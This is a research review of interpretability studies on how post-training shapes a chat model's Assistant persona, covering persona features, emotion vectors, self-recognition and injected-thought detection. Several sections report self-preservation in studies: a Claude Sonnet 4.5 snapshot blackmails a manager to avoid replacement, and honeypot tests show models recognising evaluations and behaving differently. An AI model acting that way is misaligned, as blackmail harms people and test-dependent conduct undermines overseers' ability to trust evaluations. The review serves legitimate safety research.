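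Several of the features Marks and colleagues found concerned dialogue or chatbots. One was active on a passage in which someone asks Amazon's Alexa whether it loves them, and on a chat with a bot called Olivia. Others responded to dialogue between people, and the researchers also mention computer-controlled characters in video games. One feature for dialogue and assistants was active especially consistently in conversations with Claude. When the researchers set it to a strongly negative value, Claude stopped presenting itself as an AI assistant and answered questions more like a human.

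The researchers also asked Claude questions about itself and excluded features that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features represented robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits. The same features were therefore active both in stories about such beings and in questions about Claude. But an active feature does not mean that Claude applied the concept to itself. A feature for emotions could be active while Claude explained that it has none, or a feature for dangerous AI while Claude explained that its training was meant to make it harmless.

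These results fit the idea that post-training reused features for fictional machines and other speakers. However, the SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations, and the experiment did not include the base model. The overlap between stories and self-description could already have existed in the base model, or post-training could have connected concepts that were separate there.

### Whether the Assistant formed in the same way

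Steering experiments show how a feature can affect a finished model, but they are poor evidence of how the model's character formed. When Anthropic researchers raised a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge, but this doesn't mean that post-training built the Assistant from that feature. Similarly, the toxic persona latent's effect on GPT-4o shows that the finished model can switch to a villainous character. It doesn't show that the Assistant began as an existing character that post-training strengthened.

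The amount of training also differs. Wang and colleagues studied a brief and narrow fine-tuning run, after which they expected most representations to remain similar. They note that longer and broader post-training might require other tools, such as crosscoders. Dumas and colleagues got unclear results when they applied a base-model SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which supports this concern.

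Work from 2026 has tested parts of the question more directly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering OLMo-3 towards evil or sycophancy had less effect after the model was trained on preferred and rejected answers. This supports reweighting in the step from base model to chat model, at least for unwanted traits. The previous stage, supervised training on sample answers, had weakened only the effect of steering towards rudeness, and a final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. The evidence is less clear for the Assistant's positive character. These results also measure how strongly the model responds to steering, not how active each direction normally is.

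Researchers can also change the characters available in pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues, who found that models behaved better after post-training when their pretraining data contained more descriptions of well-behaved AI, and worse when it contained more descriptions of harmful AI. The Assistant apparently draws on descriptions of AI in the pretraining data. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that such changes did not protect models from emergent misalignment. All four models became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning, including those that had behaved much better beforehand. The pretraining changes therefore shaped the Assistant's usual conduct but had little effect on how easily later training could replace it. This is a good reason not to infer the Assistant's origin from emergent misalignment.

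None of these studies rules out that fine-tuning also creates new features. Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned later, which could lead researchers to overestimate reuse. The choice of SAE adds to this problem in GPT-4o, because an SAE trained only on the base model could identify villainous characters learned in pretraining but had no latent for a character that post-training had invented.

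## Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared with its own base model

The comparisons so far have mostly measured models writing as the Assistant or as a character that takes its place. They don't show whether the Assistant's preferences and emotional states also affect text it doesn't write, such as the user's messages. Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 address this more directly. Anthropic, which developed the model, ran all of these experiments, and outside researchers cannot repeat them because only Anthropic has the base model.

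### A coin flip in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues gave the model an unfinished user message that asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The message says the coin is in the air and breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's text. Post-training does little to prepare a chat model for this, since it mainly teaches the model to write the Assistant's turns.

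In one example, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. A network that only predicted how fair coins land should give both the same probability.

The tasks came from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's tests of the model. Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks the model preferred with each of five it tended to avoid, and tried each pair twice, swapping which task was heads and which was tails. This gave 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 inputs. The swap matters because people may write "heads" more often than "tails". A model that always gave heads a 70 percent chance would give the preferred task 70 percent in half the inputs and 30 percent in the other half, for an average of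 50 percent.

For each input, the researchers calculated

P(preferred) = p(preferred side) / (p(heads) + p(tails))

which leaves out any continuation that names neither side. In the dice example, this gives 88/89, or about 0.99. The chat model favoured the preferred outcome across many of the variants, whereas the base model usually stayed near 50 percent, so the preference must come from post-training.

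The nature of this preference is less certain. According to the system card, Sonnet 4.5 strongly prefers to avoid harmful tasks, slightly prefers easier ones, and has no consistent preference between topics. The five avoided tasks were therefore probably harmful, and the result may reflect an aversion to harm rather than a general tendency for events to suit the Assistant. Testing pairs of harmless tasks would help distinguish these explanations. There should be enough harmless tasks that Sonnet 4.5 would rather avoid, since it preferred a harmless task to opting out only 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.

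### Text outside any dialogue

The Assistant's reluctance to cause harm also appears in text with no user or Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the opening of an ordinary list of instructions for making a biological weapon. The model always changed the subject immediately instead of adding another instruction. They report that post-trained models in general strongly resist writing certain kinds of extremely harmful text, whatever the format.

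Most text outside dialogue shows no such influence. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 turned an unformatted request for a cat poem into file metadata, as a base model might have. This can also happen inside a dialogue. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a common placeholder in code, the model replied with many lines of a Python script. Marks and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chat models made to repeat one word many times eventually produced text resembling their pretraining data.

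Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. Anthropic compared an early post-training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 with the final model. The activity of SAE features changed considerably on dialogues but hardly at all on documents like those used in pretraining. Whatever spreads beyond the Assistant's turns therefore seems to be limited to particular subjects. However, the comparison would miss anything that had already spread to ordinary documents during the post-training before the early snapshot.

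### Three ways to explain the spread

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations, which correspond to different views on where a model's agency lies. One is that the network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. These preferences would not depend on which character is speaking, so the network could act on them while writing as the user.

Alternatively, the Assistant's traits may leak into other writing. Post-training would then have made these traits more likely in everything the network writes, or perhaps in every character it portrays. This easily explains why a weapons manual's author would lose interest after the first step, but it explains the coin flip less easily, because the person flipping a coin doesn't control how it lands. Leakage could affect the result only if the network represented the user as someone who might misreport the flip or would never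 seriously risk the harmful task.

The third possibility is that post-training changed how the network predicts stories will go. It would then predict events that the Assistant would welcome, much as the reader of a comic novel expects the hero to have a lucky escape. This fits the coin flip well, since nobody in the story has to want the result. A more mundane version is that, if most post-training dialogues involve harmless requests, the network may have learned to predict that the conversation will turn out to be about one.

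The two behaviours may also have different causes. Marks and colleagues compare some effects of post-training to a content filter that checks all of a network's output. A filter could stop the weapons instructions, but "tails" is harmless, so to block it the filter would also have to predict what the Assistant would have to do next.

A story about an openly malicious character who hopes for tails could help distinguish the explanations. If the Assistant's traits leak into every character, this one should become less malicious. If the network predicts events that suit the Assistant, the character could remain malicious and lose the toss. Researchers could also steer the network away from the Assistant while it completes the user's message. If the preference disappeared, it would probably depend on the Assistant's character, whereas a preference of the network itself might remain.

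Marks and colleagues do not choose between the explanations, and they doubt that these observations provide much evidence about agency. They do reject the most extreme view, that a chat model still only predicts text like its pretraining data. The coin flip result supports them, because the base model was trained on that data and showed no such preference.

### Emotions that belong to any speaker

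If the Assistant's preferences affect the user's text, its emotional states might too. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions in Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions, and studies what they represent and how they affect behaviour. It doesn't claim that the model feels anything.

The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, about characters feeling that emotion, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent. They then computed each emotion's vector by subtracting the average across all emotions from the average for that emotion, a difference of averages like the one used for persona vectors. To reduce the influence of unrelated features of the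 text, they removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. The resulting vectors were active on other texts about the same emotion, even when the emotion was only implied.

The emotion vectors are not specific to the Assistant. When Sofroniew and colleagues extracted them from dialogues instead of stories, the vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly the same whether that speaker was the user or the Assistant. A separate set represented the other speaker's emotions, also regardless of which speaker was the Assistant. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The researchers infer that Sonnet 4.5 inherited these representations from pretraining.

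The vectors also give little sign that the Assistant's emotions extend into the user's turn. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those likely to suit the reply, such as a cheerful announcement about a reckless investment. They measured each vector at the end of the user's message and again on the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets of values correlated at only 0.11. Values on the colon correlated with the emotions in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message.

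In one example that complicates this, a user says they feel great after taking a painkiller, at a dose of either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. With the higher dose, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers while the model was still reading the user's cheerful message. The researchers interpret this as an assessment of the situation rather than of the user's mood. It need not be the Assistant's own alarm, since anyone who knew the safe dose might react the same way.

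They also searched for a lasting emotional state that stayed active whatever a character was saying. A classifier trained on more varied dialogues could identify hidden emotions in similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it was active on passages with little emotional content. Such a state could still exist in a form that these methods miss, or the network could use attention to retrieve earlier emotions as needed.

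### How post-training shifted the emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues gave the base and chat models the same prompts and measured the same 171 vectors in both, on the colon before the Assistant's reply. Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were emotionally difficult or were about the model's own situation.

The base model's emotional profile had a correlation of 0.83 with the chat model's on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. The researchers conclude that post-training largely preserved the profile. That is fair for neutral prompts, but the profile changed a good deal on difficult ones, where a correlation of 0.67 means that the base model's values account for only about 45 percent of the variation in the chat model's.

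The vectors that rose most included brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad. Those that fell included playful, exuberant and enthusiastic, but also spiteful and obstinate. Post-training therefore seems to have made the Assistant more subdued, less enthusiastic and less hostile. The shifts were larger in later layers, which are closer to where the model chooses its words.

The shift was nearly the same on both kinds of prompt (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger on the difficult ones. This resembles the fixed vector that fine-tuning can in effect add to a network's activations, as if post-training had moved the Assistant's mood by a similar amount everywhere. It fits a reweighting of existing emotions better than the creation of new ones for particular situations.

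Results on some individual prompts look more like reuse. When a user asked how the model felt about the possibility of Anthropic withdrawing it, the "docile" vector was active in both models. The "brooding" vector became strongly active only after post-training, while "cheerful" and "self-confident" fell. The base model replied that it would accept the decision and had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the chat model said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". An old concept had become active in a new situation, though the base model could already write a suitable reply in that situation.

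The base model's reply also described the speaker as an AI assistant that Anthropic had created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". The question mentioned Anthropic and earlier AI models but did not contain that phrase, which the base model had probably learned from text about earlier assistants. At least in a dialogue like this one, the base model could already write as an AI with a maker and a purpose, so post-training did not have to supply the idea that the Assistant is an AI.

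The comparison cannot show whether post-training created other emotional representations. The researchers used the same vectors for both models and did not measure whether the directions had changed, so if post-training rotated an emotion's direction, it could look as if post-training had strengthened that emotion. The similar profiles suggest that most vectors kept their meaning, but the direction for any single emotion could still have changed.

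### Preferences the base model already had

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the two models' preferences. They listed 64 activities, ranging from helpful to unsafe, and asked the Assistant to choose between the two in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. In the chat model, being trusted with something important scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

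When the base model completed the Assistant's answers, its preferences were highly correlated with the chat model's. The main exception was misaligned and unsafe activities, for which the chat model's preference was consistently lower. Many of the Assistant's preferences therefore seem to come from pretraining, while post-training strengthened its aversion to harm.

This bears on the coin flip, where the base model split evenly even though it had clear preferences when it answered as the Assistant. Post-training may have extended the Assistant's existing preferences to the user's text. Alternatively, the base model's aversion to harmful tasks may have been too weak to affect a coin flip, and post-training may have made it strong enough to appear anywhere. The harmless pairs suggested above would be especially useful for deciding between these possibilities, since the two models agree more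 about harmless activities.

The emotion vectors influence these preferences. The researchers steered with 35 of the vectors while the chat model read half of the activities. Steering towards "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted preferences without steering.

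Steering had stronger effects in a test in which the Assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22 percent of trials. Steering towards "desperate" by only 5 percent of the average activation size raised this to 72 percent, and the same amount of steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Concepts inherited from stories about desperate people can therefore affect what the Assistant does. The test used the earlier snapshot because the final model recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

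### Recognising tests

This growing ability to spot a test was the main finding when Anthropic compared features across post-training for the system card. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on others. They then measured which features changed most between an early snapshot and the final model. Because the SAE was trained on a snapshot from post-training, it could include features that post-training had created, unlike the base-model SAE used on GPT-4o. But the comparison left out the base model, so we can't tell which features those are.

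Several of the tests were honeypots, scenarios that give an AI a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. On the company's synthetic honeypots and its tests of research sabotage, a feature for fake or suspicious content grew most. On blackmail scenarios, a feature for machine-generated text grew most, followed by one for AI safety and the online Rationalist community, where people often discuss such scenarios.

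For the synthetic honeypots, Anthropic measured only the prompts, so the increases could not have come from the Assistant's own remarks about being tested. Post-training changed how the network represented text that someone else wrote. These honeypots also closely resembled scenarios used in training, which may have made them easier to recognise.

These features represent properties of the text rather than the speaker, so they are not identity features in the sense used here. Some of the features that declined come closer, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AI. On questions about the model's opinions, the feature that decreased most was one for an AI reflecting on itself.

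The last result seems to conflict with the increase in the "reflective" emotion vector, but the two comparisons differ. The emotion study started from the base model and measured the moment before a reply, while the system card started from an early stage of post-training and averaged over many tokens. Early post-training might have increased self-reflection and later training might have reduced it. An assistant can also sound more thoughtful while saying less about its own nature.

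Anthropic also compared the models' outputs. Before a network chooses a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models' scores:

amplified logits = z_final + α (z_final − z_earlier)

Setting α = 0 gives the final model, and α = 1 doubles the change from the earlier one. On the synthetic honeypots, amplification made the model more likely to say it was being tested, and it often said so sooner. On other prompts, amplification made the model blunter, which suggests the training against flattery had also pushed it towards rudeness.

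To find out whether recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, the researchers steered the final model away from 14 directions associated with fiction, falsehood or testing. Four were the features of interest that had grown, six were related SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one describing an AI in a test and another describing an AI in a conversation. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80 percent of 100 synthetic honeypots and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention being tested less often. For some directions, misbehaviour also rose, to at most 8 or 9 percent.

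Suppressing ten randomly chosen features as a control reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the effect. Suppressing the features under study raised misbehaviour to only a few percent in the research-sabotage scenarios, and it stayed at zero in those about financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the synthetic honeypots without any steering, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under the strongest suppression. Post-training apparently improved the Assistant's conduct in ways that did not depend on recognising a test.

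Anthropic then checked whether the activity of the four growing features predicted misbehaviour without steering. In 1,000 responses from the early snapshot, it did so better than chance, but only weakly. The features probably explain a small part of why the same model behaves well in one scenario and badly in another.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news report on these results, suggests that the model learned to recognise a setup and avoid behaviour that safety researchers dislike. The system card proposes a more innocent explanation: recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. No deception or secrecy features stood out among those that changed, though Anthropic acknowledges that its search could have missed them. When suppression did cause misbehaviour, the model usually went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its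 own goals.

Anthropic suspects that the ability to recognise tests was already present near the start of post-training and became more prominent later, which would make this another case of reweighting. The trend continued in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

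## Recognising its own text and noticing planted concepts

Researchers have found that some chat models can tell their own text from text written by others, and some can notice when a researcher has added a concept to their activations. The corresponding base models did not show either ability. Stories and interviews could teach a base model how a helpful assistant talks, but they contain almost nothing about what a particular network's answers look like or how tampering affects its activations. These abilities are therefore the strongest candidates for something post-training created.

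However, a base model can fail a test of an ability it has. It may not treat "you" in a question as referring to itself, it may be unused to the format, or it may answer yes regardless of the evidence.

### Llama 3 and its own writing

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested a small chat model from Meta and its base model. The models summarised news and Wikipedia articles and continued passages from sources such as Reddit. In one test, a model saw its own text beside someone else's and had to choose the one it had written. In a harder test, it saw a single text and had to say whether the text was its own.

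In the harder test, a model succeeded if it gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's, so guessing would score 50 percent. The chat model scored 65.8 percent on the continued passages, and 61.0 and 57.2 percent on two sets of news summaries. Its 52.3 percent on the Wikipedia texts was not clearly above chance. The base model scored between 48.5 and 50.3 percent on all four sets.

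A general bias toward answering yes can't explain the base model's failure, because the score depends only on which text makes "Yes" more probable. The base model may still have misinterpreted the question, because it continues documents, and in most documents that ask "did you write this?", the question is addressed to a person.

The chat model's texts were often longer than the human ones, and it used length as a clue. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still distinguish its own texts from human ones, but could barely distinguish them from those of other AI models. The texts evidently influenced the base model's answers too, but it used length in the wrong direction. On untrimmed news summaries, it tended to attribute the longer text to someone else, although its own texts were longer.

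A model might also recognise its own text by its familiarity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity. The chat model's continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99 percent of pairs, so choosing the text with lower perplexity would have given nearly perfect scores. But the chat model's choices had a correlation of at most 0.16 with perplexity. The clue is also not always reliable, since *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that, for Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than its own.

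### The authorship direction in both models

To find what the chat model used instead, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts that it had attributed correctly and subtracted its average activations on the human texts from its average activations on its own texts. This gave them a direction, from which they removed the parts associated with answer words such as "Yes", "A" and "I".

Adding the direction at around layer 16 could make the chat model claim to have written every text in a test set, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. Adding it at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it did not simply make the model agreeable. But it affected more than claims of authorship, since the model also claimed to be Optimus Prime, a robot made by Tesla. When the researchers removed the direction, claims of authorship fell from about 50 percent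 to under 30 percent, whoever had written the text. The chat model therefore uses this direction even when it is not being steered, at least in this test.

In the base model, the direction was also more active on model-written texts than on human-written ones. But its activity correlated with the answers only in the chat model, and only weakly. On the continued passages, the correlation was 0.11 for the model's own texts and −0.13 for other people's. Removing the direction from the base model had no effect on its answers.

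Cheerful, conversational texts activate the direction most strongly, while rude or technical ones produce activations in the opposite direction. A base model must distinguish these styles to predict text well. Post-training seems to have linked the base model's existing representation of style to the judgement "I wrote this".

Ackerman and Panickssery do not report adding the direction to the base model, the way Lu and colleagues added the Assistant Axis, or giving the base model worked examples. Such examples would have to be chosen carefully, because labelling some of the model's own texts as "mine" would teach it which style to claim. Questions about other known authors could demonstrate the format without teaching it that style.

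### What chat models recognise as their own

Later work found the ability in a larger model but cast doubt on whether it is self-recognition. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 90 percent accurate at judging whether it had written each of 40 one-sentence summaries, half of which were written by humans. But it was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries as it was about its own. It gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the summaries it produced while playing a librarian, and 0.05 to those it produced while playing a pirate. The paper therefore describes the ability as recognising the Assistant. Predictability alone does not explain this, because the model denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it could predict very easily.

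The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on text that any of the ten might have written. A model that always denied authorship would have been right 90 percent of the time, and most models did worse. They rarely claimed any text as their own, and did little better than chance at naming its author.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to the choice of task. It also found that models tend to claim the better of two texts as their own. Depending on the task, a model's preference for its own text accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the variation in how well it recognised that text. Recognition fell below chance when the other text came from a stronger model. Most models still scored above chance against models that human users rated about equally,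 so quality doesn't fully explain the results.

St. Amand and colleagues did not test base models, but their result suggests a simpler explanation for the gap in Llama. Post-training may teach a model that the Assistant writes well, and the model may then identify any text that seems well written as its own. A base model has no reason to assume that it writes well. The chat model would have learned something new about the Assistant, but it would need much less than detailed knowledge of its own style.

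Measuring entropy, a network's uncertainty about the next token, avoids the problem of asking a base model about "you". *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that entropy in five chat models was much lower in the Assistant's turns than in the user's, which might be a sign that a model recognises its own output. But post-training makes a model's output more predictable in general, so the low entropy could instead reflect a narrower range of likely answers.

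### Adding a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether models can report on their own activations. To get a direction for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, and while steering it with this direction, he asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned bread might infer the injection from its own words.

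Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Adding the same directions did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they were not simply biasing it towards that answer. The base models often claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected, and none of them did better with an injection than without. Lindsey concluded that post-training is key to eliciting the ability, but that leaves open whether post-training also creates it.

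Lindsey also tested helpful-only versions of Claude, which share the public versions' base models. Some of these reported many thoughts that were not there, while some helpful-only versions of older models did better than the public ones. Post-training can therefore change the scores considerably, even when the base model is the same.

Even a successful detection may involve less self-knowledge than it seems to. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the experiment in large open models and found that they could notice an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that a model may be sensitive to an irregularity in its processing without representing it as its own state. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a general shift towards "yes" entirely explains the apparent detections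 in small models.

### The stage of post-training that brings detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. The chat model reported an injected thought in 38 percent of trials with an injection and in none without. At all but the highest injection strength, the base model reported one in 39.5 to 41.7 percent of trials with an injection, compared with 42.3 percent of trials without.

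The base model did not answer yes more often when a concept had been injected. Its frequent false alarms do not by themselves explain this, because a model that answers yes 42 percent of the time can still answer yes more often after an injection. But the prompt says that half the trials include an injection, so a network that predicts how such a transcript would continue might answer yes about half the time without detecting any change in its own activations.

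The experimenters gave the base model plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and used concept directions from its own activations. The chat model still detected injections in plain text, though less often, so the lack of a chat template is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But when they presented the exchange as a story or a dialogue between named characters, the chat model also reported thoughts that nobody had injected. A base model may treat every version of the test as a story about an AI.

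To find out when the ability appears, the experimenters compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. They subtracted the false-positive rate from the detection rate, so a score of zero means no discrimination. After supervised training on sample answers, the score was −11.5 percentage points. It rose to +9.8 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO minimises

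L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected answers, σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The experimenters then ran their own training on 5,000 such pairs, starting from the supervised version:

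| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers randomly swapped | +0.6 |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

The contrast between good and bad answers therefore matters more than exposure to good answers. The subject of the answer pairs matters little, since pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8. Training on mathematics seems unlikely to build a detector for injected thoughts, so DPO may be bringing out an ability the network already had. But the scores do not rule out that such training happens to create a new mechanism. In Gemma's base model, DPO reached only +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat model, so Google's post-training must contribute something more.

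DPO mainly made OLMo's claims of detection depend more on whether a concept had been injected. It did much less to help OLMo name the right concept. OLMo detected and correctly named the concept in 7.0 percent of trials after the experimenters' DPO, compared with 4.6 percent after supervised training on the same preferred answers.

### The mechanism in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in Gemma's chat model to two groups of features. Many features respond to the added direction soon after the injection, and together they suppress later "gate" features that promote the answer "No". When the experimenters returned the main gate features to their usual activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

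The abstract describes this circuit as absent from base models, but the measurements are less clear-cut. The strongest gate in the chat model is most active without an injection, and less active the more strongly a direction is added or subtracted. The base model shows the same pattern much more weakly. This could mean that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism.

Changing individual layers also failed to reveal where detection happens in the base model, but this is weak evidence that the base model lacks the circuit. The test measures how each layer affects correct detection, and the base model had none. The experimenters also chose the gates by their influence on the chat model's answers, so the base model could have a different mechanism that they did not look for.

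Some of the early features in the circuit represent ordinary concepts, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite. Many gates are active on or just before negative answers to questions. A base model probably already has features for both, so post-training may have mainly created the connections between them, much as it seems to have done for authorship in Llama.

### A missing ability or an unelicited one

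Chat models can also have much of this ability without showing it. When the experimenters removed the direction behind refusals from Gemma's chat model, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Post-training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts even when it could detect an injection.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. But its intermediate activations, when translated into likely next words, showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage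 points.

The same tests would be informative in a base model. Researchers could look for signs of an injection in its middle layers, or show it transcripts in which other systems correctly report injections of different concepts. A simple classifier that detected injections from the base model's activations would prove little by itself, because any added direction leaves a trace. The classifier would also have to work on concepts it was not trained on, and researchers would have to show that the trace could influence the model's answers.

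Training the base model to report injections is harder to interpret because, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out, fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing one the model already had. The same problem applies to the OLMo experiment, in which DPO changed weights throughout the base model.

A more limited change would reduce that risk. The experimenters trained a single vector to add to the activations of Gemma's chat model on every token. It raised detection of concepts left out of its training by about 75 percentage points, still with no false positives. A fixed vector cannot detect anything by itself, so the network must already have contained most of what detection requires. If a similar vector made the base model detect new concepts, post-training probably elicited an ability that was already there. If it failed on the base model while the same method worked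 on the chat model, the case that post-training created the ability would be much stronger.

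## What the origin of a feature implies about how far the Assistant shapes computation

Even if further tests showed that post-training created Gemma's mechanism for detecting injected thoughts, it would still be unclear whether the mechanism belongs to the Assistant, as a skill belongs to a character in a novel, or to the network that produces the Assistant's turns. Interpreting such a result requires a theory of how the character and the network are related. Much of the recent debate concerns the persona selection model, in which a network learns many characters in pretraining and post-training refines one of them.

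### A distribution over characters

Marks and colleagues do not claim the central idea as their own. In 2022, Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus described how a network that predicts text comes to model the agents who produced the text. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) developed related accounts.

The 2026 version is more exact. Pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over the characters who might be speaking, and each post-training example then serves as evidence about the Assistant. If the example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, characters who would probably give that answer gain probability and the others lose it. For a character c, this resembles Bayes' rule:

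P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, training a model to use archaic bird names also made it answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, such as putting the number of US states at 38. Suppose the network initially assigns a 1 percent probability to a nineteenth-century speaker, who would use the old name half the time, while a modern speaker would use it once in a thousand times. After one example of the old name, the probability of the nineteenth-century speaker rises to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 percent.

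Post-training narrows the distribution over possible characters without reducing it to one, so the conversation can still shift that distribution. A prompt containing many examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests gives the network strong evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

The theory also allows post-training to teach new skills. No character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling external tools, so the network has to learn both the syntax and the fact that the Assistant knows it. So finding a feature that post-training created doesn't refute the theory.

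A commenter on the post argued that this flexibility would have let the theory explain the opposite of emergent misalignment just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model trained on it might have become careless rather than malicious. Marks and colleagues replied that the training examples look deliberate, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training, since malice can become more likely even if it remains rare. The commenter conceded that the opposite of the bird-name result would be harder to explain, but wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

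### Rival pictures of the network behind the character

The competing views differ mainly on how much agency the network itself has. Agency here means having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome.

On one view, the network is an agent with its own goals that plays the Assistant as a role and could change the performance to serve those goals. Critics and supporters of this view often draw the agent as a shoggoth, an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. If post-training created this agent, a comparison with the base model should find new features for goals or plans. These features should stay active and keep affecting the output when the network writes as someone else. But in an extreme version of the view, which Marks and colleagues set aside, the base model is already an agent that makes predictions for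 its own purposes. The agent would then be in both networks, and comparing them could miss it.

The opposite view is that the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system that runs characters but has no goals of its own. Post-training can change the characters or restrict what the simulator produces, but it adds no new agent. On this view, the chat model should mostly reuse character directions from the base model, at different strengths or in different contexts, and add some new features for the dialogue format, tools and restrictions. The changes should be largest in dialogues.

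A third possibility is that post-training builds what Marks and colleagues call a router, a mechanism for switching between characters. They imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads the user even though neither character is lying.

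If the network uses a router to choose between Alice and Bob, comparing the base and chat models should show that Alice and Bob are almost unchanged and that the new machinery is in the router. A search for stronger deception features would find nothing. Another commenter suggested training a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on ordinary lies by the Assistant and checking whether it also detects the switch to Bob. The commenter also asked why a router had to be simple, and Marks and colleagues agreed that the mechanism could fall anywhere between a simple router and a full agent.

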